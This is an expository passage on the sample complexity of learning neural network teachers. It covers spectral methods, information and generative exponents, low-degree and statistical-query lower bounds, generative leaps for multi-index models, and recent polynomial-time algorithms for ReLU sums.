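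The learner also needs $C(y)$, which depends on the activation, the output weights, and the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. Kovačević and colleagues note that their optimal function requires the inner products between the weight vectors, though not the vectors themselves. These inner products are usually unknown for a teacher network, so the optimal threshold is mainly a benchmark for methods that use less information.

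### A squared neuron and a ReLU neuron

For one neuron the theorem's formula is $1/\alpha_c=\mathbb{E}[(C(y)-1)^2]$. A noiseless squared neuron has $C(y)=z^2$, so

$$\frac1{\alpha_c}=\mathbb{E}[(z^2-1)^2]=3-2+1=2,\qquad \alpha_c=\frac12.$$

One example for every two dimensions is enough for weak recovery. Mondelli and Montanari proved that, in the limit of vanishing noise, no estimator succeeds below this ratio.

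A noiseless ReLU neuron also has $C(y)=z^2$ when its label is positive. A zero label implies only that $z\le0$, so $C(0)=\mathbb{E}[z^2\mid z\le0]=1$. Half the examples therefore contribute nothing to $1/\alpha_c$ while the rest contribute as before, which gives $1/\alpha_c=1$ and a threshold of 1.

The theorem requires every eigenvalue of $C(y)$ to stay above some positive constant. Both cases violate this condition because $C(y)$ approaches zero for small positive labels, which makes the weight $1-1/C(y)$ unbounded.

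The thresholds 1/2 and 1 do hold as limits when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random and $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Suppose the random labels are drawn from the same distribution as the others, but independently of their inputs. The conditional second moment becomes $(1-\varepsilon)C(y)+\varepsilon$, which is at least $\varepsilon$, so the theorem applies. The difference $C(y)-1$ shrinks by the factor $1-\varepsilon$, and the threshold becomes $\alpha_c/(1-\varepsilon)^2$. With 1% random labels, the thresholds are 0.51 and 1.02. The same argument applies to the ratio label, whose matrix $C(y)$ has a zero eigenvalue.

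The ReLU's threshold of 1 applies only to methods that use second moments. Its first moment already achieves weak recovery at any fixed positive ratio. The average of $y\,x$ has a component of 0.5 along $\bar w$, and the noise in the other directions has squared length $\mathbb{E}[y^2]/\alpha=0.5/\alpha$. This gives

$$\text{overlap}^2=\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.5/\alpha}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+2}.$$

The overlap is 0.22 with one example for every ten dimensions and 0.58 at $\alpha=1$, where the spectral estimate is still uninformative. Message passing moves away from $\hat W=0$ on its own for a ReLU because $\mathbb{E}[z\mid y]$ is not zero. This does not happen for a squared neuron, where $z$ and $-z$ give the same label and $\mathbb{E}[z\mid y]$ is therefore zero.

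With several ReLU neurons, the first moment $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal T(y)x]$ may reveal only one direction, whatever the preprocessing function $\mathcal T$. If the neurons have orthogonal weight vectors of equal length and equal output weights, then by symmetry the first moment points along the sum of the weight vectors for every $\mathcal T$.

### From weak recovery to the basin

Just above the threshold, the overlap is barely positive, so the estimate is almost as far from the truth as a random guess. The table below gives the limiting overlap for a squared neuron under two spectral methods. The first keeps labels above 1.5. Defilippis and colleagues derived the second from message passing, and their formula for it gives $\text{overlap}^2=(\alpha-\tfrac12)/(\alpha+2)$.

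| Examples per dimension | Labels above 1.5 | From message passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Better preprocessing helps most near the threshold. To be within a distance of 0.2 of the true unit vector, an estimate needs an overlap of 0.98 with it. The cut-off rule reaches this overlap at about 79 examples per dimension and the message-passing method at about 61. Both numbers are far above the methods' thresholds, and they differ by only about 30%, while the thresholds differ by a factor of two.

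Chen and Shen describe how gradient descent behaves when it starts from a spectral estimate and reuses the same examples. They study one neuron, with a fixed ratio of examples to dimensions and a loss whose gradient changes smoothly.

If the true vector is scaled so that its coordinates have mean square 1, then in the limit of large $d$ a typical coordinate of the starting point is the overlap $A$ times the true coordinate, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance $1-A^2$. Chen and Shen derive equations for how such a coordinate evolves. Each new value depends on all the earlier ones, the true coordinate and further Gaussian noise. The equations include extra terms for the dependence between the starting point and the data. Solving them gives the exact error and overlap after any fixed number of steps.

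These equations hold whenever the spectral estimate has positive overlap, even if it lies outside the basin. Predicting where gradient descent ends up also requires that, with high probability, it enters and stays in a convex region where the curvature of the loss everywhere exceeds a fixed positive constant. The number of steps it takes to enter that region must not depend on $n$ or $d$. If the step size is also small enough, gradient descent converges exponentially to a single point, and a further set of equations describes the distribution of that point's coordinates.

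Chen and Shen verify the condition for noiseless phase retrieval, where the label is $|\bar w\cdot x|$. For a student vector $\hat w$, each example contributes

$$\frac12\big((\hat w\cdot x)^2-y^2\big)^2\,h\big((\hat w\cdot x)^2\big)\,h(y^2)$$

to the loss, where the smooth function $h$ is 1 for moderate arguments and 0 for large ones. The preprocessing function squares each label after capping it at a fixed value. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the spectral estimate lies within 0.2 of the truth (up to sign), the curvature is above 1/50 everywhere within that distance, and gradient descent converges to the true vector. The proof does not say how large $\alpha$ must be.

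The loss includes the function $h$ to make the proof work. Without it, the loss is the ordinary squared loss on squared labels, and a few examples with large $(\hat w\cdot x)^2$ can make its curvature very high. The known curvature bounds for that loss require order $d\log d$ examples and a step size that shrinks as $1/\log n$, so they do not apply at a fixed sampling ratio. Physicists have conjectured that gradient descent with very small steps succeeds on the ordinary loss with order $d$ examples, even from a random start. Chen and Shen note that nobody has proved this even for a spectral start.

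## How the activation sets the power of the dimension

The spectral methods of the previous section work only if $\mathbb{E}[z\mid y]$ or $\mathbb{E}[z^2\mid y]$ varies with the label $y$, where $z=\bar w\cdot x$. For some activations, neither varies, and the threshold formula gives $1/\alpha_c=0$, so no fixed number of examples per dimension is enough. The learner then has to use moments of order 3 or higher, and the number of examples grows as $d^{3/2}$, $d^2$ or faster. At $d=10{,}000$, $d^{3/2}$ is a million and $d^2$ is a hundred million.

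Better constants cannot remove this dependence on the dimension. Two random unit vectors have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt d$ in magnitude, so their order-$j$ tensors $w^{\otimes j}$ have an inner product of about $d^{-j/2}$. At $d=10{,}000$ that is 0.0001 for order 2 and $10^{-8}$ for order 4. A random guess therefore provides less information about the right direction as the order increases.

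### The information exponent and the generative exponent

For one neuron with a weight vector of length 1, the information exponent $\ell$ is the smallest order $j\ge1$ at which $\mathbb{E}[y\,He_j(z)]$ is not zero. Ben Arous and colleagues introduced the name in their study of online gradient descent, which needs about $d^{\ell-1}$ examples when $\ell>2$.

The information exponent limits every correlational method, meaning one that uses the raw label only through averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[y\,h(x)]$, where $h$ is a function of the input. Online gradient descent on the squared loss is one such method, because the label appears in each gradient only multiplied by a function of the input. The best correlational methods need on the order of $d^{\max(1,\ell/2)}$ examples.

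A learner can do better by applying a preprocessing function $\mathcal T$ to the label first. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, determine how much this can help. They consider the conditional averages

$$\zeta_j(y)=\mathbb{E}[He_j(z)\mid y]$$

and define the generative exponent $g$ as the smallest $j\ge1$ for which $\zeta_j$ is not zero for essentially every label. For any preprocessing function,

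$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal T(y)\,He_j(z)]=\mathbb{E}[\mathcal T(y)\,\zeta_j(y)].$$

Some choice of $\mathcal T$ exposes order $j$ if and only if $\zeta_j$ does not vanish, in which case $\mathcal T=\zeta_j$ works because the right-hand side becomes $\mathbb{E}[\zeta_j(y)^2]>0$. So $g$ is the lowest information exponent that any function of the label can achieve, and $g\le\ell$. Since $\zeta_1(y)=\mathbb{E}[z\mid y]$ and $\zeta_2(y)=\mathbb{E}[z^2\mid y]-1$, the methods of the previous section cover exactly the activations with $g\le2$.

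| Activation | $\ell$ | $g$ | Examples with the raw label | Examples with the best function of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | $d$ | $d$ |
| tanh | 1 | 1 | $d$ | $d$ |
| $z^2$ | 2 | 2 | $d$ | $d$ |
| $He_3=z^3-3z$ | 3 | 1 | $d^{3/2}$ | $d$ |
| $He_4=z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | 2 | $d^2$ | $d$ |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | 4 | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |

The gap between the exponents can be infinite. If $y=z\xi$, where $\xi$ is independent Gaussian noise, the average label is zero for every input, so the raw label is uncorrelated with every function of the input. But the average of $y^2$ given $z$ is $z^2$, so $g=2$. Adding independent Gaussian noise to the labels weakens the signal but does not change $g$.

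### The third Hermite polynomial

With $y=z^3-3z$, the raw label has no moment of order 1 or 2, because Hermite polynomials of different degrees are orthogonal. Squaring the label gives $y^2=z^6-6z^4+9z^2$. The Gaussian averages of $z^2$, $z^4$, $z^6$ and $z^8$ are 1, 3, 15 and 105, so

$$\mathbb{E}[y^2]=15-18+9=6,\qquad \mathbb{E}[y^2z^2]=105-90+27=42,$$

and therefore $\mathbb{E}[y^2He_2(z)]=42-6=36$. The average of $y^2(xx^\top-I)$ is $36\,\bar w\bar w^\top$, and its leading eigenvector is the neuron's direction up to sign.

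The generative exponent is nevertheless 1, not 2, because squaring discards the label's sign, which is also informative. Cubing the label keeps the sign and exposes order 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[y^3z]=945-945+405-81=324.$$

The learner can also estimate the direction of $\bar w$ by averaging only the inputs whose labels exceed 2. Since $z^3-3z-2=(z-2)(z+1)^2$, these are exactly the 2.3% of inputs with $z>2$, so their average points along $\bar w$.

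The same idea works for every non-constant polynomial activation. Very large labels come only from values of $z$ far from zero, on one or both sides. Unless the polynomial is even, the learner can find a range of labels for which the values of $z$ are not symmetric about zero, and can then recover the direction from the first moment. Even polynomials have $g=2$. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Chen and Meka transformed the labels in 2020 to learn polynomials from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

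### An activation that hides its second moment

For $\phi(z)=z^2e^{-z^2}$, no function of the label correlates with $z^2$. This activation rises from 0 at $z=0$ to a peak of 0.37 at $z=\pm1$ and then decays, so most labels can come from four values of $z$. A label of 0.195, for example, comes from $z=\pm0.5$ or $z=\pm1.61$. Given that label, $z^2$ is 0.25 with probability 68% and 2.59 with probability 32%, so its average is 1, the same as without the label.

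This holds for every label. The label exceeds a cut-off $c$ when $|z|$ lies between two points $z_1$ and $z_2$ with $\phi(z_1)=\phi(z_2)=c$. If $\gamma$ is the standard Gaussian density, the derivative of $-z\gamma(z)$ is $(z^2-1)\gamma(z)$. For positive $z$, $z\gamma(z)=\sqrt{\phi(z)/2\pi}$. Therefore

$$\int_{z_1}^{z_2}(z^2-1)\gamma(z)\,dz=z_1\gamma(z_1)-z_2\gamma(z_2)=\sqrt{\tfrac{c}{2\pi}}-\sqrt{\tfrac{c}{2\pi}}=0.$$

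The average of $z^2-1$ is zero above every cut-off and therefore over every range of labels, so $\zeta_2$ vanishes. The terms of orders 1 and 3 vanish because the activation is even. At order 4, $\mathbb{E}[y\,He_4(z)]=-0.257$, so $\ell=g=4$.

Damian and colleagues prove that smooth, bounded activations exist for every value of $g$. They choose the points that share a label so that all the conditional averages below order $g$ are zero, then move these points continuously as the label changes, keeping the averages at zero.

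### An algorithm that reaches the optimal power

For one neuron, Damian and colleagues prove that order $d^{\max(1,g/2)}$ examples are enough for a polynomial-time algorithm and necessary for every algorithm in two broad classes.

Their algorithm can be illustrated with $g=4$. The learner needs a matrix, but the signal lies in the fourth-order tensor $\bar w^{\otimes4}$. Setting two of the tensor's indices equal and summing over them, an operation called a partial trace, turns $\bar w^{\otimes4}$ into $\bar w\bar w^\top$. Applied to the fourth Hermite tensor, it gives

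$$(\|x\|^2-d-4)\,xx^\top-(\|x\|^2-d-2)\,I.$$

The learner multiplies this matrix by $\mathcal T(y)$, averages over the examples and takes the leading eigenvector, without building the tensor. Compared with the second Hermite moment, each example has an extra weight of about $\|x\|^2-d$, whose typical size is $\sqrt{2d}$. This raises the sampling error from order $\sqrt{d/n}$ to order $d/\sqrt n$, while the signal stays constant. The error is small once $n$ is much larger than $d^2$. Using a random probe vector in both spare slots instead would require order $d^3$ examples.

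For $g=3$, the partial trace gives a vector instead of a matrix. With order $d^{3/2}$ examples, its overlap with the truth is only about $d^{-1/4}$, but this is much larger than the $d^{-1/2}$ of a random guess. The algorithm inserts this vector into two slots of the third-order moment to get a new estimate, and repeats this about $\log d$ times with fresh examples.

Up to logarithmic factors in the signal strength $\lambda^2=\mathbb{E}[\zeta_g(y)^2]/g!$, the guarantee is that

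$$n\ge \frac{C_g}{\lambda^2}\Big(d^{g/2}+\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

examples give a squared overlap of at least $1-\varepsilon^2$, with high probability. The higher power of $d$ is therefore the cost of finding the direction at all. Refining the estimate to a fixed accuracy still takes only order $d$ examples. An exhaustive search over directions also needs only order $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, but its running time is exponential.

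For even $g$ above 2, Damian and colleagues also calculate the constant at which an eigenvalue separates from the bulk. For the activation $z^2e^{-z^2}$, with the label minus its mean as the weight, their formula gives $n\approx0.5\,d^2$. Higher-order tensors can lower this constant but take more computing time, so, unlike the thresholds for second moments, it is not a limit on efficient algorithms.

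The exponent $g=4$ also depends on the weight vector having length 1. If the length is 1.1, the second Hermite moment is no longer zero, the exponent drops to 2, and the threshold formula from the previous section gives at most about 30 examples per dimension. At length 1.01, the bound is about 2,600 per dimension, or 26 million examples when $d=10{,}000$. The fourth-order method needs about 50 million for the same $d$. Near such a special activation, the constants can matter as much as the power of $d$ until $d$ is very large.

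### Two classes of algorithm

A statistical-query algorithm uses approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. At each step it chooses a function $h(x,y)$ with values between 0 and 1 and receives its average, with an error that can be about as large as the sampling error from $n$ examples. Each choice can depend on the earlier answers. Many learning methods fit this description, including versions of gradient descent that use fresh examples.

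The lower bound compares each possible teacher with a null model, in which the labels have the same distribution but are independent of the inputs. Relative to the null model, two teachers with directions $w$ and $w'$ have correlation

$$\sum_{j\ge g}\lambda_j^2\,(w\cdot w')^j,\qquad \lambda_j^2=\mathbb{E}[\zeta_j(y)^2]/j!,$$

which is about $d^{-g/2}$ for a typical pair. If this is much smaller than $1/n$, each query can test only a few of the possible directions. More than polynomially many nearly orthogonal directions exist, so a polynomial number of queries cannot test them all.

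A low-degree algorithm computes a polynomial in the data, usually of degree about $\log d$. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) uses the power method to explain this choice of degree. Suppose that the noise eigenvalues lie between $-1$ and $1$ and the signal adds an eigenvalue at $1+\delta$. The sum of the $2m$-th powers of all $d$ eigenvalues is a polynomial in the data, and the signal's term is larger than the noise terms combined once $(1+\delta)^{2m}>d$, which requires $m$ of order $\log d$. Polynomials of this degree can therefore approximate spectral methods whose signal eigenvalue is well separated from the noise, and often message passing too.

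Damian and colleagues show that if $n$ grows more slowly than $d^{g/2}$ by any fixed power of $d$, polynomials of degree $\log^2d$ cannot distinguish the teacher's data from the null model even slightly better than chance. The degree is measured only in the inputs, so the polynomials can depend on the labels in any way. Recovering the direction is at least as hard as detecting that it exists. Their bound does not rule out using more computing time to make up for less data. For $g=4$ and $n=d^2/D$, it requires a polynomial of degree about $D$, which takes time of order $d^D$ to evaluate directly.

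### What the lower bounds do not rule out

Neither lower bound covers every polynomial-time algorithm. When the labels have no noise and the activation is periodic, lattice reduction, a method from computational number theory, can succeed with fewer examples than the statistical-query bound requires. This approach seems to fail when the labels are noisy. Damian and colleagues cite a result that, under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can recover the direction for a certain noisy periodic neuron, however many examples it has.

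Researchers therefore hoped that low-degree bounds would apply to all efficient algorithms for problems with some noise and enough symmetry. Hopkins stated this as a conjecture in 2018. Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari disproved a version for longer running times in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025).

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproves the polynomial-time version of the conjecture. The counterexample is a random graph with hidden algebraic structure, and relabelling its vertices does not change its distribution. Any sufficiently small set of its edges is distributed exactly like independent coin flips, so polynomials of the relevant degree cannot distinguish the graph from a purely random one. Yet an algorithm can recognise the graph by computing the rank of a suitable matrix, in time proportional to the size of the input,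 even after random bits replace a small fixed fraction of the edges. Mao extends the construction to Gaussian data.

The low-degree theorem for neurons still holds for polynomials, but the general conjecture can no longer be used to extend its hardness result to all efficient algorithms. The exponent $g/2$ still seems likely to be right for smooth activations with noisy labels, because the counterexamples rely on special algebraic structure that these neurons are not known to have. Wein also lists one-neuron models among the problems for which low-degree predictions match the best known algorithms.

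### Several neurons and the generative leap

With several neurons, the learner may have to find the directions in stages, as in the earlier procedure for improving the probe vector. In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna define the cost of each stage. Let $S$ be the subspace found so far. The learner can compute the input's projection $z_S$ onto $S$, so it can treat the pair $(y,z_S)$ as a richer label. If $z_\perp$ denotes the remaining coordinates in the signal subspace, the next leap is the smallest order $j\ge1$ at which

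$$\mathbb{E}[H_j(z_\perp)\mid y,z_S]$$

is not always zero. The directions that appear in this tensor join $S$, and the process continues until $S$ is the whole signal subspace. The generative leap is the largest leap in the sequence. It reduces to the generative exponent for one neuron, so $g$ stands for both.

Parity functions need a large leap. Let $y=\operatorname{sign}(z_1z_2z_3)$, where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the input's components along three orthogonal directions. The label takes only two values, so every function of it has the form $a+by$ and preprocessing cannot help. A Hermite polynomial of order 1 or 2 involves at most two of the three coordinates, and the sign of the missing coordinate makes its average with the label zero. At order 3,

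$$\mathbb{E}[y\,z_1z_2z_3]=(\mathbb{E}|z|)^3=0.798^3=0.508.$$

All three directions therefore appear together, in a single leap of 3, and the learner needs order $d^{3/2}$ examples.

Adding two squared terms makes this problem easier. The function

$$y=z_1^2+z_2^2+\operatorname{sign}(z_1z_2z_3)$$

is an example of a staircase function, a sum in which each term can bring in a new direction alongside earlier ones. Flipping the signs of any two coordinates leaves the label unchanged, so the averages of $z_a$ and of $z_az_b$ for $a\ne b$ vanish at every label. The label depends on $z_3$ only through its sign, so the average of $z_3^2$ stays at 1. But $\mathbb{E}[y(z_1^2-1)]=2$, and likewise for $z_2$, so second moments reveal the plane of the first two directions and give a leap of 2.

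Once the learner has recovered this plane, it can compute $z_1^2+z_2^2$ and subtract it from the label, which leaves $\operatorname{sign}(z_1z_2z_3)$. Multiplying this by $\operatorname{sign}(z_1z_2)$ gives $\operatorname{sign}(z_3)$, whose first moment points along the third direction and has length 0.798. The leaps are 2 and 1, so order $d$ examples are enough. At $d=10{,}000$, the factor that depends on $d$ falls from a million to 10,000, although the label contains the same parity as before.

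### A spectral estimator for each leap

The partial trace fails for the parity function, because setting two indices of its third moment equal and summing gives zero. *The Generative Leap* uses a different spectral method. For a leap of order $j$, it reshapes the Hermite tensor $H_j(x)$ into a $d\times d^{\,j-1}$ matrix $\Phi(x)$ and combines pairs of different examples:

$$U=\frac1{n(n-1)}\sum_{s\ne t}K(y_s,y_t)\,\Phi(x_s)\Phi(x_t)^\top.$$

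This average over pairs of distinct examples is a U-statistic. The leading eigenvectors of $U$ form the estimate. If $K(y,y')=\mathcal T(y)\mathcal T(y')$, the expected value of $U$ is the product of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal T(y)\Phi(x)]$ and its transpose. For the parity function with $K(y,y')=yy'$, this product is 0.516 times the projector onto the three directions.

Excluding pairs with $s=t$ is essential because those terms multiply an example's noise by itself, so the noise does not average out. With them included, the method needs order $d^{(2j-1)/3}$ examples for $j\ge2$, which is $d^{5/3}$ instead of $d^{3/2}$ at order 3.

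The function $K$, called a kernel, also removes the need to know the best preprocessing function. A Gaussian kernel such as $e^{-(y-y')^2/2}$ is equivalent to using infinitely many functions of the label at once, which together detect every direction that the order-$j$ moment can reveal. After each leap, the learner replaces $y$ with the pair $(y,z_S)$ and computes a new matrix from fresh examples. In the staircase example, the kernel compares examples by their positions in the known plane, so the learner does not have to identify the teacher's axes in that plane.

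The method recovers the signal subspace to within $\varepsilon$, measured by the spectral norm of the difference between the projectors, if

$$n\ge C\Big(\frac{d^{g/2}}{\varepsilon}+\frac d{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

The probability of failure is at most $e^{-d^c}$ for some $c>0$. The constant $C$ depends on the teacher and the kernel but not on $d$, and it can be exponential in the number of directions. The basic algorithm must be given the order of each leap and the number of directions it reveals. Without this information, a learner can start at order 1 and raise the order until some eigenvalues separate from the bulk. A matching lower bound shows that low-degree polynomials need about $d^{g/2}$ examples to detect the directions revealed by the largest leap, even when the earlier directions are given.

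The leap is usually small for ordinary teacher networks. If the teacher is a sum of neurons with orthogonal weight vectors of length 1 and every moment of the neuron's output is finite, the leap equals the activation's generative exponent. If the weight vectors have length 1 and are linearly independent but not orthogonal, the leap is at most this exponent, except possibly for a set of weights with probability zero. ReLU networks of any depth, with or without biases, have a leap of at most 2. Almost every linear change of coordinates within the signal subspace reduces the leap to 2 or less, so larger leaps are generally unstable. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) also notes that almost all common models have a leap of at most 2.

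A function of the label can find the signal subspace, but it no longer separates the neurons, because squaring the sum of several neurons' outputs creates products of different neurons. The resulting moments are therefore not sums of one rank-one term per neuron. The learner can find the subspace with the transformed label and then use the raw label to find the individual directions. For example, if the neurons have activation $He_3$, orthonormal weight vectors and output weights of $\pm1$, the average of $y^2(xx^\top-I)$ is 36 times the projector onto the signal subspace. The third moment of the raw label, compressed to this subspace, then gives the individual directions. This second step needs a number of examples that barely depends on $d$, so the whole estimate needs order $d$ examples.

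### The power of $d$ and the curvature of the basin

The activation also affects learning through $\rho$, the curvature measure from the basin theorem. This measure changes the basin and the constants in the sample bound but, unlike $g$, does not change the power of $d$.

A tanh neuron has $g=1$ at every length of its weight vector, so order $d$ examples are enough to find its direction. But when the weight vector is very short, $\rho$ is close to zero and the proved basin is tiny.

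For the activation $z^2e^{-z^2}$, the difficulty is instead reaching the region around the true weights, which takes order $d^2$ examples with the known efficient methods. In that region, the loss curves about as strongly as it does for a ReLU. At length 1, the two terms of $\rho$ that measure curvature at the true weights are 0.143 and 0.086, close to the ReLU's 0.091. The theorem of Zhong and colleagues still does not cover this activation, because its slope takes both signs and the third term of $\rho$ is zero.

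## How the cost grows with the number of neurons

In the guarantee of Zhong and colleagues, the number of examples is linear in $d$ but multiplied by a polynomial in the number of neurons $k$ and the conditioning of $W$. The number of examples can still grow exponentially with $k$, because one of the polynomial's arguments is a second condition number that can itself grow exponentially with $k$.

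### The second condition number

Let $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_k$ be the singular values of $W$. The second condition number is

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_k}{\sigma_k^k}.$$

$\lambda$ is the product of the ratios $\sigma_i/\sigma_k$, so it lies between $\kappa$ and $\kappa^{k-1}$. If a teacher has ten neurons, and $W$ has nine singular values of 2 and one of 1, then $\kappa=2$ but $\lambda=2^9=512$. With nineteen singular values of 2 and one of 1, $\kappa$ is still 2 but $\lambda$ is 524,288. $\lambda$ also grows quickly for less extreme teachers. If the singular values are evenly spaced from 1 to 2, as in the simulations of Zhong and colleagues, $\lambda$ is 6.6 for five neurons, 46 for ten and about 2,200 for twenty.

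In the basin theorem, the guaranteed curvature is proportional to $1/\lambda$ and the number of examples to $\lambda^2$. Setting $\lambda = 512$ therefore multiplies the bound on gradient steps by 512 and the bound on examples by 262,144. The spectral estimate's error bound contains $\kappa$ but not $\lambda$. But the estimate must land in a basin whose proved radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/\lambda$, so the number of examples it needs also gains a factor of $\lambda^2$.

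The factor comes from a comparison of two Gaussian densities. For movements within the signal subspace, the curvature is the average of a non-negative function of $z=(w_1\cdot x,\dots,w_k\cdot x)$. This vector is Gaussian with covariance $W^\top W$, and its density satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-z^\top(W^\top W)^{-1}z/2}}{(2\pi)^{k/2}\,\sigma_1\cdots\sigma_k}\;\ge\;\frac1\lambda\cdot\frac{e^{-\|z\|^2/(2\sigma_k^2)}}{(2\pi)^{k/2}\,\sigma_k^k}.$$

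The right-hand side is $1/\lambda$ times the density of $k$ independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma_k$, which is the density that $k$ orthogonal neurons would give. The average is therefore at least $1/\lambda$ times its value for orthogonal neurons.

This comparison can be very pessimistic. One teacher with the ten singular values above has weight vectors of length 1.92, with every pair at an angle of 94.7 degrees, so its neurons are almost orthogonal. If they are ReLU neurons, the smallest curvature at the true weights is 0.0903, compared with 0.0908 for ten orthogonal neurons. The theorem's lower bound, $\rho/(\kappa^2\lambda)$, is about 0.00004 before its unspecified constant. For this teacher, $\lambda$ reflects the method of proof rather than the difficulty of the problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that, for positive ReLU sums, the parameter-recovery method of Ge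 and colleagues has complexity polynomial in $\kappa$. This also suggests that the dependence on $\lambda$ is avoidable.

### Nearly parallel neurons, and more neurons than dimensions

A large $\kappa$ is a more serious obstacle. Take two ReLU neurons with weight vectors of length 1, output weights of 1 and an angle $\theta$ between them. Lengthen one vector slightly along the bisector and shorten the other by the same amount. To first order, the output changes only on inputs for which exactly one neuron is active, and the curvature along this movement is

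$$\frac{\theta-\sin\theta}{2\pi}.$$

It equals 0.091 at a right angle and 0.00014 at 10 degrees, and for small angles it falls as the cube of $\theta$. When the angle is small, the examples therefore give very little information about how the total length divides between the two neurons. At $\theta=0$ they give none, since a single neuron of length 2 produces the same labels.

If $k$ exceeds $d$, the weight vectors cannot be linearly independent. The smallest singular value $\sigma_k$ is then zero, $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ are infinite, and the theorems of Zhong and colleagues no longer apply. The decomposition step of their algorithm fails because it requires linearly independent vectors. The algorithm also loses its main advantage, dimension reduction, because the signal subspace can fill the whole input space.

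Linear dependence can make the weights impossible to identify even when the neurons are far apart. Three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another in a plane add up to zero. Since $\max\{z,0\}-\max\{-z,0\}=z$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^3\max\{w_i\cdot x,0\}-\sum_{i=1}^3\max\{-w_i\cdot x,0\}=(w_1+w_2+w_3)\cdot x=0.$$

In any input dimension of two or more, the teacher with weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ therefore gives every input the same label as the teacher with weights $-w_1,-w_2,-w_3$. No algorithm can tell these two teachers apart, but an algorithm can still predict their labels and find the three lines along which the weight vectors lie.

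### Earlier attempts to do without conditioning

Prediction is therefore the natural goal when no condition is imposed on the weights. For ReLU teachers with positive output weights, a polynomial number of examples is enough to find an accurate predictor if computing time is unlimited. The hard part is finding one in polynomial time. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe three earlier algorithms that did not depend on either condition number, but each scaled too poorly with some other parameter.

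In 2020, Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis used the second moment to find a low-dimensional subspace that suffices for prediction, then searched through candidate networks inside it. The search takes time exponential in $k^2$, up to logarithms. For $k=10$ and an error of $\varepsilon=0.1$, $(k/\varepsilon)^{k^2}$ is $10^{200}$.

Diakonikolas and Kane shortened the search in the same year. They used higher moments to find polynomials that nearly vanish at all the weight vectors, and proved that a fairly small set of candidates covers the points where such polynomials are near zero. In 2025 they replaced the search with implicit estimates of high-order moments, which they used to approximate the teacher's Hermite expansion. This made the cost polynomial in $k$ but exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

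| Algorithm | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis, 2020 | $d\cdot\mathrm{poly}(k/\varepsilon)$, up to logarithms | $\mathrm{poly}(d/\varepsilon)+(k/\varepsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020 | $\mathrm{poly}(dk/\varepsilon)+(k/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2k)}$ | same |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, 2025 | $\mathrm{poly}(d,k)\,2^{\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}$ | same |
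| Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026 | $\mathrm{poly}(d,k,1/\varepsilon)$ | same |

The result in the last row is the first of these that is polynomial in all three parameters. It guarantees that, with probability at least 2/3, the root-mean-square prediction error is at most $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square size of the teacher's output.

### Coarse directions from a random probe

The October 2026 algorithm starts by removing the linear part of the labels. Let the $w_i$ be unit vectors, so that the positive output weight $v_i$ carries each neuron's length, and scale the labels so that no $v_i$ exceeds 1. Since $\max\{z,0\}=z/2+|z|/2$, the first moment is $M_1=\frac12\sum_iv_iw_i$, and

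$$y-M_1\cdot x=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^kv_i\,|w_i\cdot x|.$$

Flipping the sign of $w_i$ does not change the right-hand side. From here on, the learner needs only the line each neuron lies on, which is exactly what can still be identified in the three-neuron example.

The learner can also ignore neurons with very small output weights. The cut-off is $b=\sqrt\varepsilon/(4k)$, where $\varepsilon$ now stands for the target squared error. Even together, the neurons below it contribute too little to keep the learner from reaching that target. The remaining neurons are called heavy.

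To find their directions, the algorithm uses a Hermite moment of high even order, $2p+2$, none of which vanish for the ReLU. It inserts a random probe vector $u$ into all but two slots, which gives a matrix proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^kv_i\,|w_i\cdot u|^{2p}\,w_iw_i^\top.$$

Raising the overlap to the power $2p$ amplifies small differences. Suppose two neurons have equal output weights, and the probe's overlap with the first is 10% larger than with the second. The first neuron's coefficient is then 21% larger at $p=1$ and 117 times as large at $p=25$. A probe that slightly favours one direction therefore produces a matrix whose leading eigenvector lies close to that direction.

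Nearly parallel neurons cause no problem here, even if the probe can't favour one over the other. Their matrices $w_iw_i^\top$ are almost the same and, because the output weights are positive, add up, so the cluster behaves like one strong neuron. Only neurons outside the cluster need to be suppressed, so the required accuracy doesn't depend on the distances within it. If the probe favours the cluster around a heavy neuron, the leading eigenvector has an overlap of at least 0.99 with that neuron, up to sign, which puts it within about 8 degrees of the neuron's line.

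A single random probe favours a given cluster with probability at least one over a polynomial in $k$ and $1/b$. The algorithm draws enough probes to succeed at least once for every heavy neuron and collects the leading eigenvectors in a list. The list contains a good direction for each heavy neuron, along with many useless ones that the algorithm cannot yet identify.

The choice of probe determines whether the matrix can be estimated from a reasonable number of samples. The power $p$ must be of order $\log(k/b)$. If the probe is a random unit vector in the signal subspace, its overlap with a neuron is typically $1/\sqrt k$, so the signal is about $k^{-p}$, which shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/k$. With such probes, Diakonikolas and colleagues get an algorithm that uses $d^2k^{O(\log(k/b))}$ samples.

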